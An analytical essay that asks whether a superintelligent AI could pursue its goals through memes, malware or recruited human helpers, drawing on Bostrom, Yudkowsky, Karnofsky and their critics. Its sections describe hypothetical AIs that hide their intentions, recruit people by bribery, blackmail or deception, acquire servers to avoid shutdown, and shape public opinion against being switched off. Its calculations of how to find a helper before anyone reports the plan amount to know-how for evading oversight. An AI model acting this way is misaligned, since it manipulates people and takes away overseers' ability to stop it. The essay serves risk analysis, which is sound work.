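# Could a superintelligent AI reach its goals through memes or malware that people spread?

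## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that a superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI) could reach its goals through messages or malware that people spread, perhaps without ever breaking into a computer or operating a machine itself. It might write messages so persuasive that readers act on them and pass them on, or programs that people install and carry from one machine to another without knowing they are infected. This is one answer to a question that people who study the risks of advanced AI have to address, which is how a system that exists only as software could cause large changes in the physical world.

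The claim is about how a superintelligent AI could reach its goals, and it assumes that people would resist those goals if they understood them. Whether any AI would come to have such goals is a separate, large dispute, and someone who thinks it very unlikely can still ask whether spreading memes or malware through people would work. "Could" has to mean more than that success is possible, because with enough luck a chain of forwarded emails could lead to almost anything. The claim is interesting only if the method works often enough that a capable planner would choose it, or at least keep it as a backup, when it could also act directly.

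### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. His later book *Superintelligence*, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels at only one thing. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do many things no individual could, they are poor at many things one person does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time.

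The definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a superintelligence would by definition be better at persuasion than the best human persuader, and the same applies to writing malicious software. The definition doesn't settle how much this extra skill would achieve, which depends on the task. Even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, but in chess the much stronger player nearly always wins. Getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't lies somewhere between those two games, and only evidence about people can show where.

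### Direct and indirect action

An AI acts directly when it takes the decisive step itself, such as breaking into a computer or running a machine. It acts indirectly when a person takes that step, whether or not the person knows what it is for. The decisive step is the one that turns a plan into an effect, and it can be hard to identify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably be fatal to humanity. The book's online supplement *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* raises the possibility that companies will put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots on their own initiative. People would have made that possible, but the AI would be acting directly once the robots moved on its commands. An AI that writes harmful code is acting indirectly if the code can't run until an engineer approves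 it. Any long plan would probably mix direct and indirect action, so it makes more sense to classify each step than the whole plan.

Indirect action can take three forms:

- The AI gets one chosen person to do one thing, such as opening a door, signing a form or running a program. When it does this by deceiving or pressuring them, the security trade calls it social engineering.
- The AI composes a message that recipients pass on to others, who pass it on again. The AI does its work once and people supply the rest.
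- The AI writes a program that people install or carry. If the program reaches its target inside software that the target obtains from someone else, this is a supply-chain attack.

An email that urges readers to open an attached program and send it to their friends belongs to all three categories. The categories are still worth distinguishing because success with one is often weak evidence about the others.

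People who help an AI can also differ in how much they understand. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking people as ways for an AI to get help. Someone who takes the money knowing who is paying and roughly why is a knowing helper. So is someone who gives in to blackmail, though they have every reason to want to stop. A deceived helper knows they are doing something at another's request but is wrong about who is asking or what it is for. An unaware carrier, such as someone who takes an infected laptop to work, does not know they are helping at all.

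The risk of discovery differs with each kind of helper. Knowing helpers can improvise when something goes wrong, but they can also confess. Deceived helpers are useful only as long as they believe the story they were told. Unaware carriers have nothing to report, but they also can't fix problems, so whatever they carry has to work without their cooperation. Many helpers fall between these categories, such as a contractor who knows the client is an AI but sees only a harmless-looking piece of the job.

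### Memes, and whether people copy them

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), for a unit of culture that spreads from brain to brain by imitation. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots. Most people now associate the word with internet memes, as the psychologist Susan Blackmore remarks in *Gene and Meme*. Dawkins's wider sense is more useful here, since a rumour or a habit may matter as much as a picture.

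In Dawkins's view, natural selection needs only replicators, which are things that make copies of themselves and differ in how well those copies do. Genes are one kind, and he proposed memes as another. A replicator does well if its copies are long-lived, numerous and accurate. For memes, he thought the number of copies mattered much more than how long any single copy lasts. Memes also compete, mainly for attention, because a brain can do only one or a few things at once.

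In Dawkins's account, a meme spreads because it appeals to the people it reaches, whether or not it does them any good. It need not benefit its author either, which is a problem for an AI trying to use memes to reach its goals. Someone who starts a rumour, for example, has little control over which version others enjoy repeating, and that version is the one that survives.

Describing memes as infections or parasites can make people sound helpless, but this apparent loss of control comes from the metaphor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) points out that one can describe the spread of a scientific hypothesis either as a struggle between selfish memes or as scientists choosing theories for their explanatory power. Memetics, the attempt to build a science on Dawkins's idea, has also never become well established among researchers. "Meme" is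 therefore a handy name for an idea, phrase or practice that spreads because people copy it from one another, and calling something a meme is no evidence that people cannot resist it.

Even the word "copy" is open to dispute. Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied, because a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it a little. He responded by defining the meme of Darwin's theory as only what everyone who understands the theory has in common, leaving out individual differences.

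The French anthropologist Dan Sperber (2005) argued in *An Epidemiology of Representations* that listeners treat words as evidence of what the speaker means, and combine it with everything they already know to build a thought of their own. Communication is therefore not "a xerox machine copying contents from one mind to another". Imitation works in much the same way. Someone who watches a cook make a soufflé and then tries it at home wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce the cook's exact gestures or the soufflé's defects. Their changes are not copying errors, because they never set out to copy.

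Songs, recipes and ideologies still stay recognisable as they pass through thousands of people. Sperber argues that this is because the changes move them towards what he calls cultural attractors, which are versions that people's shared habits of mind and circumstances tend to produce repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a related possibility with a Victoria sponge. You eat a slice at a friend's house and bake one the next day from a recipe you have known for years. Your friend's cake caused yours, and the two are very similar, but you didn't get the recipe from your friend. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, had already made the general point that a causal chain linking very similar items does not prove that anyone inherited a meme.

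As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in defense of memes that cultural items only need to resemble each other closely enough, whatever process maintains the resemblance, and that some really are copied even if many are not. According to Scott-Phillips, both main schools of research on cultural evolution accept that people reconstruct what they pick up, but disagree about how much this matters.

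Drift matters a good deal for an AI that wants a particular result. A few rounds of retelling would probably ruin an instruction that certain people must follow on a certain day. Drift may do no harm if the aim is looose, such as a general distrust of some institution. It could even work in the AI's favour if the message started close to an attractor, though attractors can be peculiar to one community, so the AI would have to know that community well. Conformity offers only limited help. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which a tendency to adopt the most common version of a belief keeps it stable across a population, even though individuals learn it badly. A newly planted message starts out rare, so the same tendency would work against it.

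But people don't retell everything they pass on. Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* counts sharing a Facebook post and retweeting as strongly preservative transmission. A forwarded message arrives word for word, so each reader reconstructs only what it means and what to do about it.

### Viruses, worms and trojans

Malware's main advantage over memes as a vehicle is that it travels as a file, so it does not depend on anyone understanding it. Malware is software made to do something its user does not want. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it more formally, in terms of unauthorised processes that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The names for types of malware are confusing, but the distinction that matters for this claim is whether a person has to do something for the malware to spread.

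A virus typically needs a person to do something before it can spread. It puts copies of itself, possibly altered ones, into other programs, and under the definition in NIST's *virus* entry, it runs when someone or something starts the infected program. A 2005 NIST bulletin gives opening a file as a typical trigger. A worm can spread without a person's help. Route Fifty's *The mutating malware monster demands new defenses* (2013), a report on NIST's guidance, describes worms as self-replicating programs that can run without user intervention, and an overview by IEEE, the engineers' professional association, explains that they cross networks by exploiting weaknesses in the services running there.

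A trojan is malware disguised as a legitimate application so that people will install it. It does not copy itself, so it reaches more people only if someone passes it on or if many people download it from the same place.

A pure worm therefore falls outside indirect action, because machines spread it and an AI that released one would be acting directly. Viruses and trojans depend on people, but one careless click is enough, while a meme needs someone who cares enough to repeat it. Actual programs often mix the types. For example, a program may need an employee to open a file before it can enter an office network, then spread across that network unaided.

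### Four conditions

For an AI to reach its goal through something that people spread, four things have to be true together:

1. People act. They open the file, believe the message or do what it asks.
2. The thing spreads onward from the people it first reaches. (The usual measure is the reproduction number, R: the average number of further people to whom each person reached passes it on.)
3. The result still serves the AI's goal after all that passing on.
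4. Nobody stops it in time.

A forwarded email attachment shows how each can fail while the others hold. Suppose someone wants a program to run on the computers in a company's payroll office. They don't have an email address for anyone there, so they email the program to a few people in the sales department, with a note saying that colleagues might find it useful.

The salespeople may delete the email unread, in which case nobody has acted. They may open the attachment, find it dull and forward it to no one. People have then acted, but the program has run on only a few machines in sales and never reaches payroll. Or they may like it so much that they send it to friends and family. It then spreads to several hundred homes, but the sender gains nothing because none of them has any connection to the payroll office. Or the program may run in payroll, but a technician notices something odd on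 the first afternoon and removes it from every machine before the sender can use it.

The case where everybody forwards the file but the sender gains nothing is the easiest to overlook, because it looks like success from outside. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement mentions a language model that, "without even trying", caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. This is fair evidence that machine-written text can get a crowd to act. But it doesn't show whether an AI could get a crowd to do the particular thing it wanted, because the model had no aim that the crowd could have served.

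The conditions also conflict, since a feature that helps a plan meet one may make it harder to meet another. A message that reaches more people reaches more who might find it suspicious and report it. A simple, vague message survives retelling better than a precise one but is less useful for most purposes. A more skilled AI might reduce these conflicts.

Paying or deceiving one chosen person needs only three of the four conditions, since nothing has to spread. The person has to act, the act has to serve the goal, and nobody may step in before it does. The AI can word its request for that one reader and correct misunderstandings as they come up, so its purpose can't get lost in retelling. But it gets only what one person can do, and it may lose the whole plan if that person goes to the police. A documented case of an AI hiring someone for an errand would therefore not be a test of onward spread,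 and a finding that most messages die out after a step or two wouldn't be evidence that a bribe would fail.

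## The theoretical argument that people would carry out an AI's plans

In an early version of the argument, the AI needs only one human helper. Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) imagines an AI that suddenly becomes much smarter than any human and wants to build advanced machinery. It does the design work itself and emails orders to companies that already sell the services it needs. It can't handle objects over the internet, so it finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool with a cover story into receiving the deliveries and following some instructions. Yudkowsky imagines this taking about a week from the moment the AI solves the underlying scientific problem.

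The helper has very little to do in this plan, and doesn't have to share the AI's aims or understand the science. The hard part is the science, which the scenario assumes the AI has already worked out. Readers who find the scenario far-fetched probably doubt the science or the speed, rather than whether someone would follow odd instructions for money.

An AI that wants one errand done also needs only one helper, whereas changing what a country thinks requires persuading large numbers of ordinary people. The AI can search everyone with an email address and settle for whoever is most desperate or least curious. Findings about how people respond on average are therefore weak evidence about whether it would find a helper.

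Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument in the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They compare the AI with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and suggest that a superintelligence might need no more than a couple of assistants in the right place. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less. Users demanded it back in large numbers, which surprised some of the company's researchers. GPT-4o had not been trying to recruit supporters, and they ask readers to imagine a model that was. The episode is good evidence that people will campaign for a chatbot they like. But asking for a product back takes little effort, and these users wanted it for themselves. Getting people to make sacrifices for the AI's own purposes could be much harder.

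### Persuasion as one superpower among six

A chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "superpowers", abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on that chapter, names six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards doing what it wants. Hacking would also help it escape, and would let it steal money, hardware and infrastructure.

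Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with the social manipulation superpower could therefore get people to do a great deal, almost by definition. The dispute is over whether any AI would acquire it. Bostrom argues that an AI could use some skills to gain others. For instance, one that was very good at AI research could give itself better social skills.

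In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI also depends on people for only a limited time. It first improves itself, then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly only until it is ready to act openly. At that point it might begin by killing people so that they can't resist. Hacking and social manipulation can each get the AI out of human control, so an AI that had one of these skills might not need the other. If people turned out to be very hard to manipulate, the claim that an AI could work through them would fail, but Bostrom's case for a takeover could still hold.

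### Human-level AIs in large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AIs can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but have no superhuman skills. He asks what would happen if a very large number of them co-operated against humanity, for whatever reason.

He estimates the number by comparing the cost of creating such an AI with the cost of running it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that creating the first one takes about 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that created it could then provide

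10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about five billion, so the copies would equal roughly 6% of it. The inputs are rough guesses for an AI that arrives around 2036, and the result changes in proportion to them. If a copy cost ten times as much to run, there would be 30 million. Karnofsky expects the number to grow in any case, because the copies could earn money and rent more computers.

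People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would need some computers that people couldn't reach. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could help with this. The AIs might recruit them by manipulation, deception or threats. They might also sincerely tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat them better if they help. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice anything wrong. Karnofsky thinks this could work even in a world that deliberately ran very few AIs. A single AI with a few allies could rent more and more servers, and from outside it might look like some people running a trading business.

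None of this requires the AI to be more persuasive than a capable human. Fraudsters and spy agencies already recruit people by the same means. In *Superintelligence 8*, a participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book suggested that an AI with plenty of money and ordinary human social skills could probably get AI researchers to help it. Running many copies would also give the AI more time for each person than human recruiters have. With 300 million copies, there would be about one for every 17 people of working age. The AIs could give months of full-time attention to each promising candidate, and would need to succeed with only a few.

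Karnofsky's version depends on the copies co-operating in secret, perhaps for years, and he assumes this rather than arguing for it. He expects people would catch some AIs misbehaving but keep using the technology. He compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, where people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning. The comparison supports his argument less than he suggests, because governments have uncovered many plots early, and a plot with millions of members has many chances to leak.

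### A slow, cultural takeover

The version closest to memes is *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post online by November 2025. It describes a hypothetical AI that understands history and human psychology extremely well but can't seize power by force, or thinks the attempt too risky because people would shut it down if they noticed. The AI is also confined to one large data centre, since it would lose much of its ability if it moved. So it tries to make shutting it down unpopular. It builds a devoted following, and institutions begin to cater to that following because they benefit from doing so. Over time the society's values change, until people themselves relax the limits on what the AI may do.

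The post's main idea is that those limits depend on what a society wants. If an AI can change what people want, it can change the limits without breaking any of them.

This plan has two advantages over the others. The AI only needs many people to object if anyone tries to switch it off, so the plan can work even if the message changes a good deal as people retell it. Growth also helps to protect the plan, because a popular movement becomes harder for politicians to attack as more people join, whereas most secret plans become easier to discover.

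The argument is weakest in its evidence that people would join. The post says that 25 to 30 per cent of the public seem to switch readily to fanatical new beliefs, but supports this only with a general appeal to history. Even if the figure were right, movements split and their leaders develop aims of their own, so a large following might not stay loyal to the AI that started it.

The author calls the idea very uncertain and accepts two large restrictions: it would require a long period in which AI could persuade whole populations but still couldn't take over by other means, and one AI would have to be well ahead of the rest. The author also considers whether such a campaign would be just as risky for the AI as using force, and answers that people watch for open threats more closely than for gradual changes of opinion, and that the AI could keep each step small. One commenter added that the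 AI needn't be scheming. A company could order such a campaign to win public support, or a system trained to please its users could drift into one.

A superintelligence would excel at engineering and programming as well as psychology. The AI in this post lacks engineering and programming ability, so it is not a superintelligence. The post is therefore more informative about a weaker AI with few other options than about what a superintelligence would choose.

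### The argument in six premises

Taken together, these texts give an argument with six premises. The condition that each one supports follows it in brackets.

1. An AI with an internet connection can write to people, pay them and make agreements with them, as a remote worker can. (People act.)
2. Some people will take a step that serves a plan they would oppose if they understood it, because they want the money, fear a threat, believe a false story or have come to trust the AI. (People act.)
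3. The AI can find enough of these people, through greater skill or through sheer numbers. (People act.)
4. What they do still serves the AI's goal, either because the AI asks for something simple and can check the result or because the goal is loose. (The result still serves the AI's goal.)
5. The people whom the AI reaches pass its message or program on to enough others. (The thing spreads onward.)
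6. The AI gets what it wants before anyone able to stop it understands what is happening and acts. (Nobody stops it in time.)

The theoretical argument is much stronger for hired and deceived helpers than for memes or infected files. A meme or program that people carry depends on premise 5, which these texts support least, while an AI that hires or deceives one person does not need it. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Karnofsky mostly describe helpers whom the AI recruits, and hacking in their scenarios is mainly something the AI does itself. Only the memetic cocoon post relies on people spreading an idea to one another, and it assumes that they would.

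Premise 2 has the most support from ordinary life, since people fall for frauds and give in to blackmail every day. Premise 6 is harder to defend, and each author defends it differently. Yudkowsky's AI acts too fast for anyone to react, Bostrom's hides its intentions, and Karnofsky's operates through property that legally belongs to people. The AI in the memetic cocoon post eventually becomes too popular to shut down.

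### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky also tried to show how far an AI could get by talk alone. In 2002 he twice played an AI confined to a computer, while another player, the gatekeeper, had to talk with him by text for at least two hours and try not to let him out. Both gatekeepers released him, although he would have paid the first $10 and the second $20 for refusing. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether what worked would also have worked on someone guarding a real AI. Gatekeepers who gave in could lose money, but they put nobody in danger. Yudkowsky himself calls the results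 "strictly anecdotal evidence". His rules also barred him from offering real bribes, did not count a release won by trickery and stopped the gatekeeper from consulting friends. Most of the scenarios above rely on bribes and tricks, and a real guard could ask a colleague for advice, so we can learn little from the games about hired or deceived helpers. The games do suggest that someone who can't imagine being talked round might be persuaded anyway.

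### Whether cleverness gives control over people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked the idea that greater intelligence brings control over others. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words, he asked how Stephen Hawking would have got his cat into a carrier. Hawking was far cleverer than the cat and could have studied its behaviour for years, but he couldn't have persuaded it to go in if it didn't want to. Hawking's disability is part of the comparison, because an AI on a server would also be unable to act physically and would have to talk to people to reach its goals. Cegłowski added that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the argument.

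The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports Yudkowsky's work, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an AI needing to move a cat could hire someone online to do it. MIRI also says that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. Someone who can only talk or write to them can therefore still persuade, hire or blackmail them.

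The reply works against the cat example, at least for a single helper, because most people can read a job offer and want the money, and a cat can't do either. The reply is weaker against Cegłowski's worry that a very different mind might misjudge people. An AI that misjudges most people can still hire the few it judges correctly, but to run a mass campaign it has to judge a whole population well.

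In Cegłowski's second example, the stronger side had weapons as well as brains. Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus in the 1930s, but the birds scattered and escaped. MIRI answers that repeated contests favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. That answer is reasonable for a long struggle, but an AI that has to stay hidden may not get many attempts.

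The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more general version of this objection in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligence might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but nothing like the power people have over mice. His objection applies strongly to Bostrom's version of the argument, which relies on an AI's skill, but hardly at all to Karnofsky's, since that relies on large numbers of AIs.

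In the same talk, Cegłowski imagines visitors in funny robes who argue that a UFO is coming and that you should join them. You can't find a flaw in their argument, but you can tell from everything else you know that this is a cult, so you shut the door. He takes the idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed that he found each crackpot history convincing until he read the next one, and concluded that he shouldn't trust himself to judge such arguments. Someone who thinks this way can reject an argument without finding a flaw in it, so a better argument won't necessarily persuade them.

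This seems to me Cegłowski's strongest point against mass persuasion, because a strange and urgent message is the kind that triggers the habit.

A person deceived into helping an AI may never see a strange argument that would make them suspicious, because they may receive only an ordinary request from what looks like an ordinary client.

### Whether people are gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more systematic reason to doubt that mass persuasion works. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker stands to gain. They tend to reject a claim if these checks give them no reason to accept it. He argues that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising mostly fail when they go against their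 audience's views, and that their apparent successes often come from telling people what they were already inclined to think.

He also argues that people who repeat a false rumour often don't act as they would if they really believed it, so an AI's meme could spread widely without getting anyone to act.

Mercier was writing about people persuading other people, and there are two ways to argue that an AI would do better. The first is that people decide what to believe using signs of trustworthiness that an AI could learn to provide. It could be accurate and helpful for months before it asked for anything, and by then most people would have good reason to trust it. The second is that the AI needn't oppose anyone's beliefs, because it could find groups whose views already suited its purposes and encourage them. That would fit Mercier's evidence, but it would restrict the AI to goals that some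 large group already partly shares.

His evidence partly applies to the deceived helper, since such a person can also ask whether a story makes sense and who benefits from it. But it mainly concerns how people usually respond, and frauds succeed even though most people ignore them. It barely applies to the paid helper, who only has to believe that the money will arrive.

### Whether AI will out-persuade trained people

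The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. This is part of their wider view that AI will change society over decades, while people and organisations keep most of the control. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

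The words about self-interest make this prediction narrower than it may seem. Someone who changes their answer to a survey question after talking to a chatbot has given up nothing, so the prediction could be right even if chatbots are excellent at changing opinions. Experiments that compare chatbots with skilled human persuaders can test the prediction only if the listener has to give something up by agreeing.

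If the prediction is correct, it seriously weakens the versions of the argument that rely on superhuman persuasion, including the memetic cocoon and Bostrom's social manipulation superpower. It leaves Karnofsky's version largely unaffected, because trained humans already persuade some people to hand over their savings or betray their employers, and an AI that only equalled them could try the same in millions of conversations at once.

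The prediction also only partly covers hired helpers, because taking a well-paid job isn't obviously against anyone's interest. It may still be against the helper's interest if the job contributes to a disaster that harms them along with everyone else. But the AI only has to hide the disaster from the helper, not persuade them to accept it.

### Finding a helper before someone raises the alarm

The objections from Mercier and from Narayanan and Kapoor do little to weaken the case for a plan that needs only one helper, so the main obstacle to that plan is the risk of discovery. An AI that approaches many people to find one helper gives many people the chance to report it.

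A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time. Each person has a probability *p* of agreeing to help and a probability *q* of making a report that ends the plan, and otherwise ignores the request. The chance that the AI finds a helper before such a report is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

If one person in a thousand would help and one in a hundred would stop the plan by reporting it, the AI succeeds about 9% of the time. If those figures are reversed, it succeeds about 91% of the time. Approaching more people doesn't change these odds, because each additional person might either help or report the plan. The AI can improve its odds only by choosing people better or making its requests look less suspicious, and a superintelligence might be very good at both.

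The calculation treats every approach as independent and ignores the possibility that a helper agrees and later has second thoughts. It also makes *q* look simpler than it is, because *q* is the chance that a report leads somebody to stop the plan, not just the chance that somebody complains. People receive suspicious messages all the time and usually delete them, and when they do report one, often nothing happens. Whether one paid or deceived helper would be enough therefore depends a good deal on who receives such reports and whether they can recognise several odd requests as parts of the same plan.

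## A simple model of spreading through people

The writers who expect an AI to work through people say little about how many would pass its message on, or what would happen if most of them didn't. The simple model below illustrates how the parts of such a plan depend on each other. Its inputs are invented, except where a source is named, and it can't show how likely any real plan is to work.

### How far a message gets

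Suppose that everyone who receives a message knows ten people who haven't seen it, and has a 5% chance of passing it to each of them. On average, each recipient passes it to half a person, so the reproduction number is one half:

R = contacts per person × chance of passing it to each contact = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

If the AI sends the message to 10,000 people, they pass it to 5,000 more, who pass it to another 2,500, and so on until it dies out after about 14 steps. Mathematicians call this a branching process. For N starting recipients and any R below 1, the total is

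N + NR + NR² + … = N ÷ (1 − R).

With R = 0.5, the message reaches 20,000 people. With R = 0.9, it reaches 100,000. If R is above 1, each step reaches more people than the last until the message runs out of new people to reach.

A disease usually starts with one person, so it needs an R above 1 to get far. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, point out that big companies can manage with a lower R because they can start by advertising to a huge number of people. A laundry detergent campaign with an R of 0.041 began with about 961,000 people and reached about 41,000 more. A gun-control petition with an R of 0.583 more than doubled its audience. A shorter version of the article, published in Harvard Business Review in 2007, gives the formula above and its assumption that R stays constant.

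In practice R changes from step to step. In the detergent campaign, every 1,000 people in the starting group brought in about 36 others. Every 1,000 of those brought in about 140, and the rate later rose to around 200 per 1,000. People may pass something on more readily when it comes from a friend, or those who respond to a friend may be keener to begin with. Either way, an AI that writes to strangers should expect R to be lowest at the first step.

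But an AI that can easily write to many people doesn't need a message that spreads by itself. It can reach 100,000 people by writing to 10,000 with an R of 0.9, or by writing to all 100,000 with an R of zero. The second method also lets the AI choose who gets the message and control its content. The disadvantages are that more people hear from a stranger rather than a friend, and that spam filters and investigators are more likely to notice a large mailing.

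### Whether an instruction survives

If an instruction has a 90% chance of surviving each retelling, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten. If altered versions spread as well as the original, N ÷ (1 − 0.9R) people receive the instruction intact. With 10,000 starting recipients and an R of 0.5, about 18,000 of the 20,000 people reached get it intact. With an R of 0.9, only about 53,000 of the 100,000 do. A message that dies out quickly has few chances to change, and long chains seem to be rare online. Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* reports that at most 6% of adoptions in six domains were more than one step from a starting person.

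The invented 90% is close to one real measurement. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced thousands of messages that Facebook users copied by hand before the site had a "share" button. For one popular message about health care, 89% of copies were exact and 11% contained a change. Many of the changes were harmless, such as adding "thinks that" at the start so that the message read as a continuation of the user's name. But some people changed how long readers should keep the message up, from the rest of the day to the next 24 hours, and later copies inherited the new wording. Across all the messages, how often a message changed had no overall effect on how many times people copied it, so an AI's message could spread just as widely after it had stopped being useful to the AI.

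People also preserve some details better than others. In *Copying fidelity of functional and non-functional features in ni-Vanuatu children*, children copied marble runs from one another. The shapes of the pieces affected how a run worked, but their colours didn't. On average, a shape had a 63% chance of surviving to the seventh child and a colour only 9%, or roughly 94% and 71% per step. Copying a toy is different from repeating a message, but an unexplained detail in an instruction may get lost easily, as the colours did.

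The sum also assumes that each person hears the message only once. Altay, Claidière and Mercier explain in *It happened to a friend of a friend* (2020) that most information disappears when people pass a story along a single chain, but can remain stable when they hear it from several sources. Suppose everyone hears an instruction from three people, each of whom has a 10% chance of garbling it, and accepts it only if at least two of them have it right. If the errors are independent, about 93% of people still have the correct version after ten steps, compared with 35% in a single chain. But few people will hear a message three times if it is dying out, so the AI would have to make it very common or send the repeats itself.

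Computer code avoids most of this trouble because machines copy it exactly and can check the copy for errors. The "share" button also copies text exactly, though readers still interpret the text for themselves. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) argues that the button has made copying and pasting posts obsolete. Code can still fail on a machine that differs from the one it was written for, and identical copies are easier for security software to recognise.

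### Asking many people at once

Suppose now that the AI asks 300 people for a favour and each has a 1% chance of complying. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If each person also has a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the AI will almost certainly both find a helper and be reported.

If a single report ruins the plan no matter when it comes, the AI does better by approaching fewer people. Assuming nobody both complies and reports, the chance of getting at least one helper and no reports from *n* people is 0.99ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ. This chance peaks at about 25% when *n* is 69 and is below 5% when *n* is 300.

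With the same inputs, the earlier formula for approaching people one at a time, *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*), gives 50%, because it leaves out reports that arrive after the AI has found its helper. The time the plan needs therefore matters as much as the number of people who comply.

These figures also assume that recipients act independently, but people who work together or have had the same security training may not. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI's cover story works. If it works, each person has a 2% chance of complying, and if it doesn't, nobody complies. Each person's overall chance of complying is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one helper among 300 people falls from 95% to about 50%. Dependence can also help the AI avoid being reported. If there is an even chance that the request looks harmless to everyone, the chance that nobody reports it rises from 5% to about 50%.

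Many reports also lead to no action. If authorities act on only one in ten, each recipient has a 0.1% chance of prompting them to step in, and the chance that nobody prompts them to is about 74%. If the favour takes an hour but an investigation takes a week, the AI may succeed even if several people report it and the authorities believe them all.

### How quickly people give away a secret

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure something close to the alarm rate. He asked how long a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He assumed that each conspirator has the same small chance of giving the secret away each year, independently of the others, and that any leak would expose the plot.

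He estimated this chance from three real cases:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, for which he assumed 30,000 people and six years until exposure
- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people and 25 years)
- misleading forensic work at the FBI (500 people and six years)

In each case he assumed that the chance of exposure by then had been at least one half, and calculated the leak rate from that. His lowest estimate, from PRISM, was about four leaks per million people per year. The FBI case gave a rate about 60 times higher. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, but only about 1,250 could keep it for ten years at the same risk.

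If 300 people knew about an AI's plan, Grimes's rates would give a chance of exposure between about 0.1% and 7% in the first year. This is far below the 95% chance of an alarm in the invented example, because his conspirators are insiders who generally want to keep the secret. A stranger who gets an odd request has no such reason to stay quiet. The estimate therefore applies better to knowing helpers than to everyone the AI approaches. It barely applies to unaware carriers, since Grimes counts only people who know enough to reveal the deception.

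His paper has serious problems. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that in some of the paper's graphs the chance that a plot had already been exposed fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations and replied that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. He is right that this error doesn't affect those conclusions.

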